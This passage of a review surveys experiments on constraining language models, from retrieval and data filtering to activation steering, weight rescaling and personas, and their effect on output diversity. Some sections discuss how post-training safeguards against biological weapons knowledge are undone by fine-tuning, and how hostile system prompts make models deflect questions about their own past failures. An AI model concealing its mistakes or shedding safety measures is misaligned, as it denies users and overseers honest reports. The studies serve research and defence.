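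Nguyen and colleagues also proved that masking can't lower the chance of a correct answer when the prompt and the model's reasoning are fixed and the mask applies only to the final answer. As in the previous section, masking divides an allowed answer's probability by the shares of probability that survive the mask along its path. No share can exceed 1, so the division can't lower the answer's probability.

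The proof assumes that the constraint allows the correct answer. If the answer is 2.5 and the mask permits only whole numbers, its probability falls to zero. The same happens to any form of the answer that the scorer accepts but the mask forbids. The proof also doesn't cover a mask that changes the reasoning, because different reasoning may lead to a different answer.

Even when the assumption holds, masking can raise the probability of a wrong answer more than that of the correct one. In the PyTorch example from the previous section, the theorem guarantees that masking won't make the correct function less likely, but a wrong function still became the most likely output.

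### Why accuracy doesn't settle the question of diversity

The theorem is about the probability of a single answer, whereas diversity depends on how probability is spread over all the acceptable ones. A mask can make every acceptable story more likely and still leave one of them far more likely than the rest. The experiments don't measure diversity either. A model that gives the same correct answer to a mathematics problem every time gets full marks, and Nguyen and colleagues ran most of their tests at a temperature of zero, which leaves almost no variation to measure.

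Parikh's prompts, by contrast, have more than one correct answer, since "oak" and "larch" are equally correct trees. A format can therefore leave accuracy unchanged while it narrows the choice among correct answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 may be an example. In Lee and colleagues' tests, asking it for a format raised its accuracy by about one point on average. In Parikh's, asking it for JSON reduced the number of different answers in four attempts from about 1.7 to 1.3. That is a small sample from one model, but a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the drop in variety.

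## Experiments that restrict what a model knows or consults

A format limits the shape of an answer but not the information the model can use. Developers can also curate that information, either by filtering certain material out of the training corpus or by leaving training unchanged and giving the model a chosen collection to draw on as it generates text. They can also supply a structured specification for the output to follow, such as a library of game-design patterns or the facts of a fictional world. For the children's story generator, a specification might list the characters and rules of the village where the story takes place.

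### How retrieval works

Most systems that consult a collection use retrieval-augmented generation. With a library of approved picture books, it works like this:

1. Software splits the books into passages and computes an embedding for each one.
2. When a child asks for a story about a lonely heron, the software computes an embedding of the request.
3. It finds the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the request.
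4. It adds these passages to the prompt, usually with an instruction to rely on them.
5. The model writes its reply one token at a time, as it would with any other prompt.

Retrieval is a soft constraint on what the model writes, although the collection strictly limits what the software can look up. The retrieved passages make some words more likely but don't set any word's probability to zero, and the weights still hold everything the model learned in training. A model trained on Grimm's fairy tales can therefore put a wolf in the story even if no approved book contains one.

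### The variety of claims

Retrieval could make answers more varied by adding material that the model wouldn't have used, or less varied by tying every answer to the same few passages. Wright, Masud and colleagues measured this for factual answers in *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025). They asked 27 models about 155 topics, such as democracy and the Berlin Wall, with 200 differently worded prompts per topic. A model split the answers into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

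Wright and colleagues' diversity score works like the Vendi score but treats any two claims as either identical or unrelated, so it estimates how many distinct claims a system makes about a topic. Because it takes a larger sample to capture the claims of a system that makes many rare ones, they trimmed the samples so that each covered about the same estimated share of the claims its system could make.

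Without retrieval, the models scored about 940 on average. Adding passages from the top 20 Google results raised this to about 1,600. The text of the top 40 web pages scored about 3,110, so retrieval closed about 30% of the gap. GPT-5, the most varied model, reached 2,621. Newer models were mostly more varied than older ones, but larger models were less varied than smaller ones.

The searches ran from the United States, and retrieval helped more with American topics than with those of most other countries. Across countries, the variety of the search results correlated at 0.73 with how much retrieval helped. Restricting retrieval to a narrow collection should therefore produce a smaller gain, or none. The score counts false claims as well as true ones, and it measures diversity rather than novelty, since a claim copied from a web page isn't new.

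### Ideas from a reading list

In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) had models propose research ideas in 15 areas of machine learning, given either the topic alone or the topic plus the titles and abstracts of eight papers. They compared five ways of choosing the papers. The main comparison used four models from 2025 and papers from 2026, so the papers were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

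Ideas that a model generated from the same eight papers were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas it generated with no papers. Wang and colleagues used five methods to select papers, each producing ten different sets per topic. When they pooled the ideas from all ten sets, the ideas from four of the methods were 10.2% to 18.1% more diverse than those generated with no papers. The fifth method, which followed chains of citations, made almost no difference, and its sets of papers were the most alike. Variation in the source material may help explain the gain that Wright and colleagues found, because they deliberately varied which passages each prompt received.

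A few papers in each set dominated the ideas. To estimate each paper's influence, Wang and colleagues removed it from the prompt and measured how much the model's probabilities for the same text changed. When they identified the most influential paper for each of an idea's four parts (the motivation, the core idea, the approach and the plan for testing it), they found only one or two different papers out of the eight in 79.3% of ideas. The first paper in the prompt received 21.7% to 34.5% of the measured influence even when the list was shuffled, compared with 12.5% for an equal share. A story generator that always consults the same books in the same order may therefore keep drawing on one of them. Rotating the books should help more than asking for more stories from the same ones.

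Average quality and novelty changed little. Wang and colleagues scored novelty against the eight papers and then against related work from a web search. The second comparison tests whether an idea that differs from the papers is also new to the field. A language model gave the scores, which on a sample of 20 ideas correlated moderately with those of three human raters for novelty (0.68 and 0.50) and weakly for quality (0.31). The diversity figures use mean pairwise embedding distance, the measure that Su and colleagues advise against. The gain in diversity from retrieval may also be temporary. With the 2026 versions of the same four model families, retrieval slightly reduced diversity on average, mainly because the newer models were more varied without any papers.

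*AgentIdeaBench* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared giving models a curated reading list with letting them search for themselves. Models proposed hypotheses in 40 subfields of five sciences. Three models, two of them also among those tested, scored the hypotheses from 1 to 10 on several qualities, with originality weighted most heavily. Models given a curated list did not score significantly higher than models given only the name of the subfield. Models that ran their own searches scored 0.23 points higher than models given only the name. Compared with the curated list, searching raised feasibility by 1.21 points and clarity by 0.63, but left originality about the same. Strong models gained most from searching, and the weakest did worse with it.

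Access to the papers accounts for little of this gain. When Mo and colleagues gave each model a ready-made list of the papers it had found in its own search, most of the advantage disappeared. The benefit seems to come from alternating between searching, reading and revising. A model can also do this within a fixed collection, so a publisher could let it search freely within the approved books.

The flat originality score is harder to interpret. Mo and colleagues gave their judges related papers and forbade them to overrule this evidence from memory, so that they wouldn't call an idea new only because they had never seen its source. But *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) reports that judges that had correctly dismissed an idea as unoriginal sometimes changed their verdict after reading five retrieved papers, because none of the five fully covered it. Vague ideas can also score well. *ResearchStudio-Idea*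 (2026) describes "novel-but-empty" proposals that match no earlier work because they contain so little detail.

Adding papers from other fields to a collection may help novelty more than simply adding more papers. In tests of *IdeaScientist* (2026), a system that generates research proposals, retrieving papers from other fields produced more novel ideas than retrieving from the same field. The difference was largest when proposals were compared with work in the home field, as expected for ideas borrowed from other fields. On the strictest measure, which compared each proposal with solutions that a model could derive from close prior work, the score rose only from 33.5% to 35.7%.

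Retrieval had little effect on originality in programming. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues, 2025) reused the Codeforces problems from Lu and colleagues' experiment and added three passages from coding tutorials, documentation and existing programs to each prompt. Across five models, the share of techniques absent from human solutions changed by between −5% and +3% of its original value. The passages may have been unhelpful because the problems are written as short stories and the tutorials are technical. Banerjee and colleagues didn't try retrieval on their story-writing task because there was no obvious collection to retrieve from.

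These experiments also do not show whether ideas were faithful to their sources. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly a paper influenced an idea, but a model can misread a paper and still be influenced by it.

### Design patterns as a specification

A specification, unlike most retrieved passages, states what the output must contain. In the game-design experiment, where none of the 4,160 scripts compiled, Liu and Tatar used 26 patterns that each describe a kind of goal, such as rescuing someone or evading an enemy. Each script had to build a scene for one pattern inside an existing Unity project. In the direct condition, the model read a description of the pattern and wrote the code. In the other three, it wrote a structured plan of the scene before the code. The first of these required no particular fields in the plan, the second required seven, and the third added detailed types and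 four consistency rules.

| Condition | Attempts that timed out | Logged errors | Errors that referred to things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38–52% | 329 | 121 (37%) |
| Plan with no required fields | 86–92% | 216 | 18 (8%) |
| Plan with seven fields | about 96% | 243 | 53 (22%) |
| Plan with fields, types and rules | 97–99% | 217 | 45 (21%) |

Liu and Tatar credit the structure with reducing errors in which the code assumed something that the project or the game engine didn't contain. One common error, replacing a method that didn't exist, disappeared. But the largest reduction came in the condition with no required fields, so the human-written specification can't be the main cause. Writing a plan first may have helped. Timeouts may also have lowered the count, because Unity stopped any attempt that took longer than two minutes, and errors that would have appeared later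 went unrecorded.

More structure also caused some errors. In the Ownership pattern, each object has to change colour and add one to a count when the player touches it. The plans required the models to name the script and the variable for each object, and the models invented plausible names that the project didn't contain. Direct prompting produced generic code with no errors of this type, but with plans the errors rose to 9, 14 and 16 as the specification became more detailed. A specification that requires a detail without supplying it can make a model more likely to invent one. Liu and Tatar acknowledge that larger models may fail in different ways.

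### The facts of a fictional world

*TaleFrame* (2025) describes a system that writes stories from a specification of entities, events, relationships and an outline. Using all four gave the best control over content but not the highest creativity, and the paper attributes the lower creativity to the constraints.

The contents of the specification also matter. *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) removed parts of a system's structured memory of a fictional world, one at a time. Removing the links between events did the most damage overall. Removing the store of possible worlds lowered creativity and plot development. This suggests that a specification can support invention if it records possibilities as well as settled facts.

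Some facts in a fictional world have to stay hidden from some of its characters. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote 480 scenes in which a character couldn't hear or understand a secret that another character said. The prompt contained the secret, and most models could correctly state what their character perceived. Even so, the characters played by 11 open-weight models often used the secret. They used it 67 percentage points more often than expected from guessing when they couldn't understand the speech, and 72 points more often when they couldn't hear it.

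Giving the model only what the character could observe stopped the leak. Withholding information is therefore more reliable than asking a model to ignore it. But this worked because the secret appeared only in the prompt. If a model learned something in training, leaving it out of the prompt doesn't remove it, so developers have to act before the prompting stage.

### Removing material before training

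Developers who want a model to lack certain knowledge can delete the relevant text from its training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter deleted every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in the final stage. A milder version passed flagged documents in the final stage to a classifier, which kept nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

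The filtered models did no better than chance on one test of the removed knowledge, in which they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. Their scores on general tests of knowledge and common sense didn't noticeably fall. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas safeguards added after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics.

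The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract in the prompt. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence they tested withstood further training combined with an abstract in the prompt. Filtering therefore offers little protection if a model can search the web for what it never learned. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that 10,000 training steps is not much for a determined attacker, who may find it harder to collect suitable text than to run the training.

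Filtering whole documents discards harmless text, since a long article may contain only one dangerous paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A classifier marked the medical tokens, and the researchers either did not train the model to predict them or replaced them with a placeholder.

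Filtering tokens reduced ability in biology less than filtering documents did, for the same loss of medical ability. Token filtering also became more effective as models grew. The largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Training on medical text could restore the knowledge, but the model trained with placeholders needed 13 times as much of that text as a model treated with RMU, a method for erasing knowledge after training.

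Rathi and Radford found that token filtering made it easier to teach a model to refuse questions about the filtered topic. After the same refusal training, the model trained with placeholders refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without becoming noticeably more likely to refuse other questions. They suggest that this model only had to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

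These results may not apply to a rule about tone. Earlier experiments that filtered out toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to provoke into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness. A model trained without gory stories could still frighten a six-year-old with a dark wood and a creaking door, because doing so takes no specialist knowledge.

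### The unmeasured cost to originality

Neither filtering experiment measured creativity. O'Brien and colleagues used tests with a single correct answer, and warn that removing so much text may change a model's behaviour in ways that standard tests miss. A blocklist doesn't distinguish a laboratory protocol from a thriller about an epidemic, so some of the deleted documents may have been useful to a novelist. Rathi and Radford found no major drop in the quality of answers to general requests, but didn't measure how varied the answers were.

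Gaps in knowledge can also make a model's output unusual but not good. One of Rathi and Radford's filtered models generated the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria. A novelty metric might score that answer highly even though it is useless.

In *Creativity in AI as Emergence from Domain-Limited Generative Models*, Chutaux (2026) argues that a bounded corpus can be a source of creativity because it gives a model a coherent world to work within. Chutaux trained one image generator on a collection of pictures, and it mostly stayed close to them. A second generator, which also drew on literature from the same period, produced more varied forms. But the second generator was a type designed to depart from known styles, so the literature may not explain the variety. Chutaux describes the images but does not measure their novelty or diversity.

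A direct test on language models would take fairly little effort, because O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtered and unfiltered models, which share an architecture and a training budget. Other researchers could give the same story openings to both and compare the diversity and quality of what they write.

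## Interventions on activations and weights

Developers have to filter training data before training, but they can impose soft constraints on a finished model by shifting its activations while it writes or by rescaling some of its weights. These interventions are useful for establishing causes, because researchers can keep the prompt fixed, vary the strength of a single intervention and see how the output changes.

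### Extracting and applying a steering vector

A language model processes each token through a series of layers. At each layer the token has its own activations, usually a list of several thousand numbers. To make a steering vector for gentle stories, developers compare two sets of examples:

1. They collect pairs of passages on the same subjects, one gentle and one menacing.
2. They run the passages through the model and record the activations at one layer.
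3. They average the activations for each set and subtract the menacing average from the gentle one.

The result is the vector v. During generation, the software replaces each token's activations h at that layer with

h' = h + αv

and the later layers continue from h'. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the text towards menace. Suppose the activations were only two numbers long, and gentle passages averaged (3, 1) and menacing ones (1, 1). Then v is (2, 0), and an α of 0.5 turns (1, 4) into (2, 4). The second number, which might represent the story's setting, stays the same. Real traits are rarely so neatly separated, so a push towards gentleness may also change other things.

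### Moving only the tokens that need it

Adding the same vector everywhere also moves tokens that were already gentle. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) compares this uniform addition with two projection-aware methods, which first calculate how far along the steering direction each token lies. A simple classifier trained to separate the two sets of examples supplies the steering direction, usually close to the difference of averages, and a boundary between the sets. Both methods leave a token alone if it is on the right side of the boundary. Otherwise, one moves the token to a fixed target and the other reflects it across the boundary.

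Let p be a token's position along the direction, m the boundary, s the target and g the gap between the two averages. The new positions are:

- uniform addition: p + αg, for every token
- shift to target: s, if p is below m
- reflection: p + 2α(m − p), if p is below m

Suppose menacing passages average −2 and gentle ones 2, so that g is 4, and the boundary is 0. With a target of 2 and an α of 1 for the other two methods, three tokens move as follows:

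| Starting position | Uniform addition | Shift to target | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (clearly menacing) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| −0.5 (slightly menacing) | 3.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 (already gentle) | 7 | 3 | 3 |

Uniform addition moves the gentle token to 7, far beyond a typical gentle passage. Shifting to a target gives both menacing tokens the same value along this direction. Reflection keeps their values distinct and barely moves the borderline one. Activation capping, a related method for keeping a model's persona stable, also changes activations only when they leave a permitted range.

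The settings that worked best in practice were much stronger than these. For honesty, Herbster and colleagues used an α of 4 for reflection, which would move the token at −3 to 21. Their target for honesty was 36 standard deviations above the average honest response, although averages over whole responses vary much less than single tokens.

### Restoring honesty and compassion

Herbster and colleagues tested the three methods on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B with system prompts (standing instructions that a developer gives a model) designed to suppress honesty or compassion. In the honesty test, the prompt described a failure by the model in an earlier session, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and told it to deflect questions. The affected user then asked about it. In the compassion test, users described emotional difficulties. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 100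 for the trait and, separately, for coherence, which appears in brackets:

| Model and trait | Good prompt, no steering | Hostile prompt, no steering | Hostile prompt, uniform addition | Hostile prompt, shift to target | Hostile prompt, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 93 (95) | 24 (94) | 75 (89) | 77 (87) | 62 (89) |
| Llama, compassion | 81 (94) | 25 (88) | 78 (87) | 75 (91) | 71 (95) |
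| Qwen, honesty | 94 (95) | 31 (94) | 80 (93) | 66 (92) | 54 (93) |
| Qwen, compassion | 83 (95) | 20 (91) | 71 (95) | 77 (95) | 78 (95) |

Steering recovered most of the lost compassion but less of the lost honesty. Much of the effect depended on steering the prompt's tokens as well as the reply's. With uniform addition, Llama's honesty score rose to 75 when Herbster and colleagues steered both, but only to 38 when they steered the reply alone. Steering may therefore work partly by weakening the hostile instruction before the model starts to answer.

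The honesty vector also worked in situations it wasn't built for. On MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, shifting to a target raised Llama's honesty from 54% to 81%. The vector came from the original Llama, but it also worked on a copy that further training on risky financial advice had made less honest.

The methods differed more in their side effects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Llama scored 82.2% without steering. With reflection, it scored 78.9% using the honesty vector and 82.1% using the compassion vector. Uniform addition lowered the score by about 13 and 7 points, respectively. Shifting to a target lowered it by 4 points with the compassion vector but 16 with the honesty vector, because ordinary exam text fell on the dishonest side of the boundary and the software moved it too. Reflection preserved general ability best of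 the three, but it recovered the least honesty on both models.

Herbster and colleagues also had the steered model talk to an unsteered copy of itself that played the user, for five turns in the honesty test and ten in the compassion test. They counted how often the steered model reused sentences or four-word runs from earlier turns. Llama repeated itself most with uniform addition and least with reflection. In the compassion test, the share of repeated four-word runs within a single reply rose from about 4% to 18% by the ninth turn with uniform addition, but stayed stable with reflection. These counts are the closest the study comes to measuring diversity, but they only cover repetition within a conversation, so they would not detect a model that tells many children the same story.

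### Where steering fails

Honesty and compassion may be unusually easy targets. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, made vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and compared steering with a prompt that described the behaviour. GPT-4.1 scored how well the output showed it, from 0 to 100:

| Target | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
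| Undesirable behaviours, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak's explanation is that a steering vector can change how a model speaks but can't supply the facts it needs to portray Marie Curie convincingly. A publisher could therefore try steering for a gentle tone, but should put the names and customs of a fictional village in the prompt. Steering was also unreliable for formatting. It produced double spacing but often did worse than prompting at making the model write in capital letters, which a grammar could enforce.

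As Bas and Novak raised the steering strength α, the target behaviour usually became stronger and then weaker, while coherence fell throughout. Steered output averaged 49 for coherence and 44 for relevance to the question, compared with about 88 and about 80 for prompting. These averages may overstate the decline, because the experiments included strengths well past the best one and used the same layer for every behaviour. Herbster and colleagues searched for a good layer and strength on much larger models, and their steered output scored at most 8 points lower for coherence than output from the good prompt.

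Developers can't easily predict which vectors will work. Across the 50 behaviours, the separation between the two sets of examples had almost no correlation (−0.05) with how well steering worked. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), however, reports that steering a model towards particular types of question worked better than prompting for at least five of seven types, though high strengths again made the text less fluent.

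*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) attributes the damage to activations that drift from those the model normally produces. The later layers then receive input unlike what they learned to handle, and the text becomes repetitive. Past a certain steering strength, the intended effect levels off while the repetition gets sharply worse. *Steering at the Source* (2026) adds that coherence breaks down sooner when steering exaggerates a trait than when it suppresses one. Standard tests of knowledge and fluency didn't predict the breakdown, so developers need to read or score the steered text itself.

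### Keeping activations within a normal range

If unusual activations cause the damage, software could limit how far it pushes them. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) chooses the steering strength, α, separately for each token. The method records activations from examples of the target behaviour and finds the region that contains 95% of them. It then applies the largest α that keeps the token's activation inside that region or, if none does, the α that brings it closest.

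In the one-dimensional example, suppose that 95% of gentle passages lie between 0 and 4. The method moves the token at −3 up by 7 and the token at 3 up by 1, so both end at 4. Uniform addition moved the token at 3 to 7. The full calculation uses several dimensions and allows more movement in directions where the examples vary more.

Vogels and colleagues tested in-distribution steering on three open-ended tasks with six models of about 1 to 9 billion parameters. Their main score is 1 if steering corrects every answer that lacked the target behaviour and 0 if it makes no difference. The method averaged about 0.55, compared with 0.32 for a fixed α of 1 and 0.27 for a fixed α of 1.5. Its text was slightly less natural, with a perplexity of 4.7, while the fixed strengths had 4.3 and 4.6. An earlier adaptive method scored only 0.18 and had a perplexity of 7.7, so adjusting the strength doesn't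 help unless something also limits it.

The comparison is slightly biased towards the new method, because Vogels and colleagues tried only two fixed strengths and didn't tune them for each model. They also didn't measure diversity, and keeping activations close to those of existing examples could favour typical gentle stories over strange ones that are just as gentle.

### Effects on diversity

In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered two OLMo models towards four faults, including toxicity and sycophancy, to produce training data for software that detects such faults. They measured the diversity of the responses, partly by how much compression software could shrink a batch of them, since repeated wording compresses well. Stronger steering made the responses less diverse and less coherent.

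The loss mattered in practice. Detectors trained on steered responses beat detectors trained on prompted ones in only 41 of 136 configurations, and in those 41 the steered responses showed the intended fault while staying coherent and diverse. However, each response in a batch answered a different prompt, and the measures compared wording, so the results don't measure how much plots would vary if a steered model answered the same request many times.

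Geometry suggests one reason a strong vector might make outputs more alike. Suppose two stories have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 90 degrees apart. Adding (10, 10) to both gives (11, 10) and (10, 11), which are only about 5 degrees apart. The distance between them hasn't changed, but most language models rescale activations to a standard size before using them, so the later layers receive two nearly identical inputs.

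But steering can also increase diversity. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) had four models write short training texts in 11 languages, including Maltese and Sundanese. One kind of steering vector pointed towards the desired language, and another pointed from machine-translated text towards text written by people. Applying either kind about a fifth of the way through the network made the texts more diverse, and classifiers trained on those texts usually became more accurate.

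The direction of the vector may explain why these results differ from Deshpande and colleagues', since human writing is a much broader target than sycophancy. The layer and strength also matter. Cegin and colleagues found that Llama models often produced repetitive or empty text at the higher strengths they tried, all between 1 and 4, while Gemma models remained stable at 100. A strength that works for one model family is therefore a poor guide to what will work for another.

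### Pushing parallel outputs apart

A single fixed steering vector pushes every output the same way. *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (2025) describes this as confining a model to narrow modes of behaviour. In *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering*, Zhu, Cheung and colleagues (2026) instead have a model write several answers to the same request in parallel, and they push the answers apart at every token.

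Their method treats each answer's activations as an arrow. Two arrows of length 1 form two sides of a parallelogram, whose area is 0.17 if they are 10 degrees apart and 1 if they are at right angles. With more answers, the area becomes a volume. The software adds another arrow of fixed length to each one, choosing the added arrows to make the volume as large as possible while keeping them at right angles to one another. (Mathematicians call the set of such perpendicular arrangements a Stiefel manifold.) An exact search is too slow to run at every token, so Zhu and colleagues use one approximate step that takes about 3% as long and comes within about 2% of the best result.

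In the first experiment, small models wrote 20 tests for each program in a set, and Zhu and colleagues measured coverage, the share of each program's lines that the tests ran. For Qwen3-1.7B at a temperature of 1, coverage rose from 60% with ordinary sampling to 91% with steering. Most of this gain probably isn't due to diversity, because coverage from a single test also rose, from 57% to 82%. The other 19 tests added about 3 points without steering and 9 with it. Steering also raised the share of tests that ran without errors from 12% to 42%, which is surprising for a method designed to increase variety and suggests that ordinary sampling was working unusually badly.

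In the second experiment, models proposed four scientific ideas for each of 118 keywords, and GPT-4.1 mini scored them from 0 to 10. The fluency score, which covers the number and variety of ideas, gives a clearer picture of diversity:

| Qwen2.5-3B | Fluency | Originality | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.2, ordinary sampling | 2.68 | 6.04 | 5.69 |
| Temperature 0.2, steering | 5.09 | 6.04 | 5.62 |
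| Temperature 1.0, ordinary sampling | 5.42 | 6.22 | 5.50 |
| Temperature 1.0, steering | 5.81 | 6.30 | 5.45 |

At a low temperature, steering nearly doubled fluency without making the ideas more original. Raising the temperature to 1 increased fluency slightly more and needed no access to the model's activations. Steering at a temperature of 1 added a further 0.4 points. Steering is therefore most useful when there is another reason to keep the temperature low, such as avoiding errors in code. It added little running time in three of four tests, but for this model the time rose from 3 to 5 seconds per question.

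### Rescaling weights for creativity

Developers can also steer a model towards creativity by changing its weights. *CreativityNeuro* (Schapiro, Park and colleagues, 2026) starts with short prompts that ask for creativity, such as "Surprise me", and others that don't, such as "Be precise". As the model processes each set, software scores every weight's importance by multiplying the weight's size by the size of the activations it acts on. It selects weights that rank near the top for the creative prompts but not for the others, and multiplies them by 1 + α. If α is 0.5, a selected weight of 0.2 becomes 0.3. The method needs no examples of creative writing and no further training.

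Schapiro and colleagues tuned it for six models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on the unrelated-words test that Doshi and Hauser gave their writers. The modified models scored on average at the 94th percentile of human results, compared with the 88th for prompted models. Activation steering also reached the 94th percentile, but only with a vector made from high- and low-scoring word lists. Vectors made from the short prompts did no better than prompting.

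In a more demanding test of whether the improvement carried over to other tasks, 720 people rated outputs from the two methods without knowing which came from altered models. The models listed unusual uses for everyday objects in one task and designed game-show challenges in the other. Rescaling weights raised originality by 0.36 standard deviations for unusual uses and 0.40 for game-show challenges. With a gain of that size, an output from the altered model would be rated more original than one from the unaltered model about 60% of the time. For unusual uses, the gain was statistically significant in four of the six models. Activation steering did not reliably improve originality on either task.

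The alternative uses also became less useful. Schapiro and colleagues call this a predictable result of the trade-off between novelty and utility, and point out that the unmodified models' more original answers also tended to be less useful (a correlation of −0.49). They cite Varshney's limit, but small models probably operate well inside it, so the loss may not have been inevitable. A combined measure of originality, surprise and usefulness rose by 15%, which could easily be chance (p = 0.18). Raters scored the game-show challenges only for creativity and originality, so the scores would not show a loss of quality.

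Both interventions also reduced mode collapse. On the word test, each original model's ten most common words made up 25.5% of its output on average. Rescaling weights cut that share to about 15%, and activation steering cut it to 19%. On the longer tasks, Schapiro and colleagues used embeddings to compare each model's answers with one another. Activation steering reduced their average similarity by 6.6% for alternative uses and 3.0% for game-show challenges, while rescaling weights reduced it by 2.4% and 5.5%. The same intervention can affect diversity and originality differently. For alternative uses, activation steering increased diversity more, but only rescaling weights reliably made the answers more original to human raters.

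The rescaled models also lost about 3 percentage points on MMLU. Schapiro and colleagues tried to prevent this by not rescaling any weight that ranked highly for MMLU questions. This roughly halved the number of rescaled weights, but accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points. They conclude that the same weights support both inventive and factual answers, though they acknowledge that their way of scoring weights may be responsible for the result. If they are right, one remedy is to have a rescaled model propose ideas and an unaltered one check them.

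### Access to the model

All these methods require access to the model's activations or weights. Anyone can apply them to models with downloadable weights, such as Llama and Qwen, but customers of a closed commercial model can't unless its provider offers the option. Extracting and applying a steering vector requires software that can read and change activations as the model runs. CreativityNeuro changes the weights once, after which the model runs on ordinary software.

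Steering is easier to adjust, because an operator can change α for each request, and it barely slows the model. Herbster and colleagues measured 61.3 milliseconds per token with reflection and 60.9 without steering, a difference within the noise. But whoever runs the model can just as easily remove or reverse the vector. Bas and Novak used steering to raise a model's score for hallucination by more than 60 points over prompting. A steering vector can therefore constrain people who only send prompts, but not people who control the weights. Even for people who only send prompts, the evidence is limited, because Herbster and colleagues used fixed hostile prompts, not prompts that an attacker kept adjusting to get around the steering.

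## Experiments with personas

Developers can use personas without access to a model's activations. Some assign the model a single character, such as the story generator's kind grandmother, to keep every answer within bounds. Others rotate through many characters so that answers to the same request differ.

### Sets of personas for variety

*Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of building a set of five personas from 997 descriptions of invented people, using an embedding of each description. One method, coverage, picks five that lie close to as much of the pool as possible, which makes the set representative. Another, dispersion, picks the five whose closest pair is furthest apart, which makes the set extreme.

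A third method, evolution, first enlarges the pool. A language model rewrites the most isolated descriptions, using written feedback on how unusual each one is, and the software keeps the rewrites that fall in sparsely populated regions. One result was a retired Latvian lieutenant colonel who arranges flowers competitively and treats garden pests as an insurgency. Dispersion then picked five descriptions from the enlarged pool of 1,869.

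Moon and colleagues tested the sets on the alternative uses task, a standard creativity test. Gemma-4-31B listed 25 uses for each of seven everyday objects, such as a tin can. Another model scored the uses from 1 to 5 for originality and utility, and people sorted them into categories:

| Condition | Originality | Utility | Categories per valid use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request for common uses, no persona | 1.68 | 4.86 | 0.16 |
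| Request for alternative uses, no persona | 2.63 | 4.30 | 0.29 |
| Alternative uses, random personas | 2.78 | 4.28 | 0.33 |
| Alternative uses, evolved personas | 2.97 | 4.08 | 0.43 |
| Alternative uses, personas written for the task | 3.29 | 3.59 | 0.56 |
| Alternative uses, gibberish personas | 2.85 | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Creativity-enhanced prompt, no persona | 3.17 | 3.38 | 0.50 |
| Creativity-enhanced prompt, evolved personas | 3.31 | 3.38 | 0.58 |

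The creativity-enhanced prompt, which defines a creative use, raised originality by 0.54 over the plain request for alternative uses but lowered utility by 0.92. Evolved personas raised originality by 0.34 and lowered utility by only 0.22. Adding them to the creativity-enhanced prompt made the uses slightly more original with no further loss of utility. The scores correlated with human ratings at about 0.6.

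Moon and colleagues also report that evolved personas increased diversity by 78.8%, but they measured diversity as a volume in five dimensions. Stretching a region by about 12% in every dimension increases its volume by the same amount. The average embedding distance between uses rose by 14%.

Their data only partly support their claim that the gains come from how far apart the personas are. Dispersed sets produced more widely spread answers than representative sets in all 12 matched comparisons. But the personas that a model wrote for the task were more alike than the random ones, and they still led to more categories of use than the evolved ones. Relevance to the task may matter more than distance. If so, a story generator would gain more from five kinds of storyteller than from five people with nothing in common.

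Personas can also reduce quality more on other tasks. On five open-ended requests from a collection called Infinity-Chat, 50 responses to the same request had an average Vendi score of only 1.4 without a persona, compared with 2.2 with random personas and 2.8 with evolved ones. But the average quality score, out of 5, fell from 4.84 without a persona to 4.43 with random personas and 3.48 with evolved ones. These scores came from a model whose ratings matched human ratings only weakly on this test, so the true size of the loss is uncertain. Moon and colleagues conclude that the personas didn't make the model neglect the task, because 99% of the responses with evolved personas were valid.

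### Personas made of nonsense

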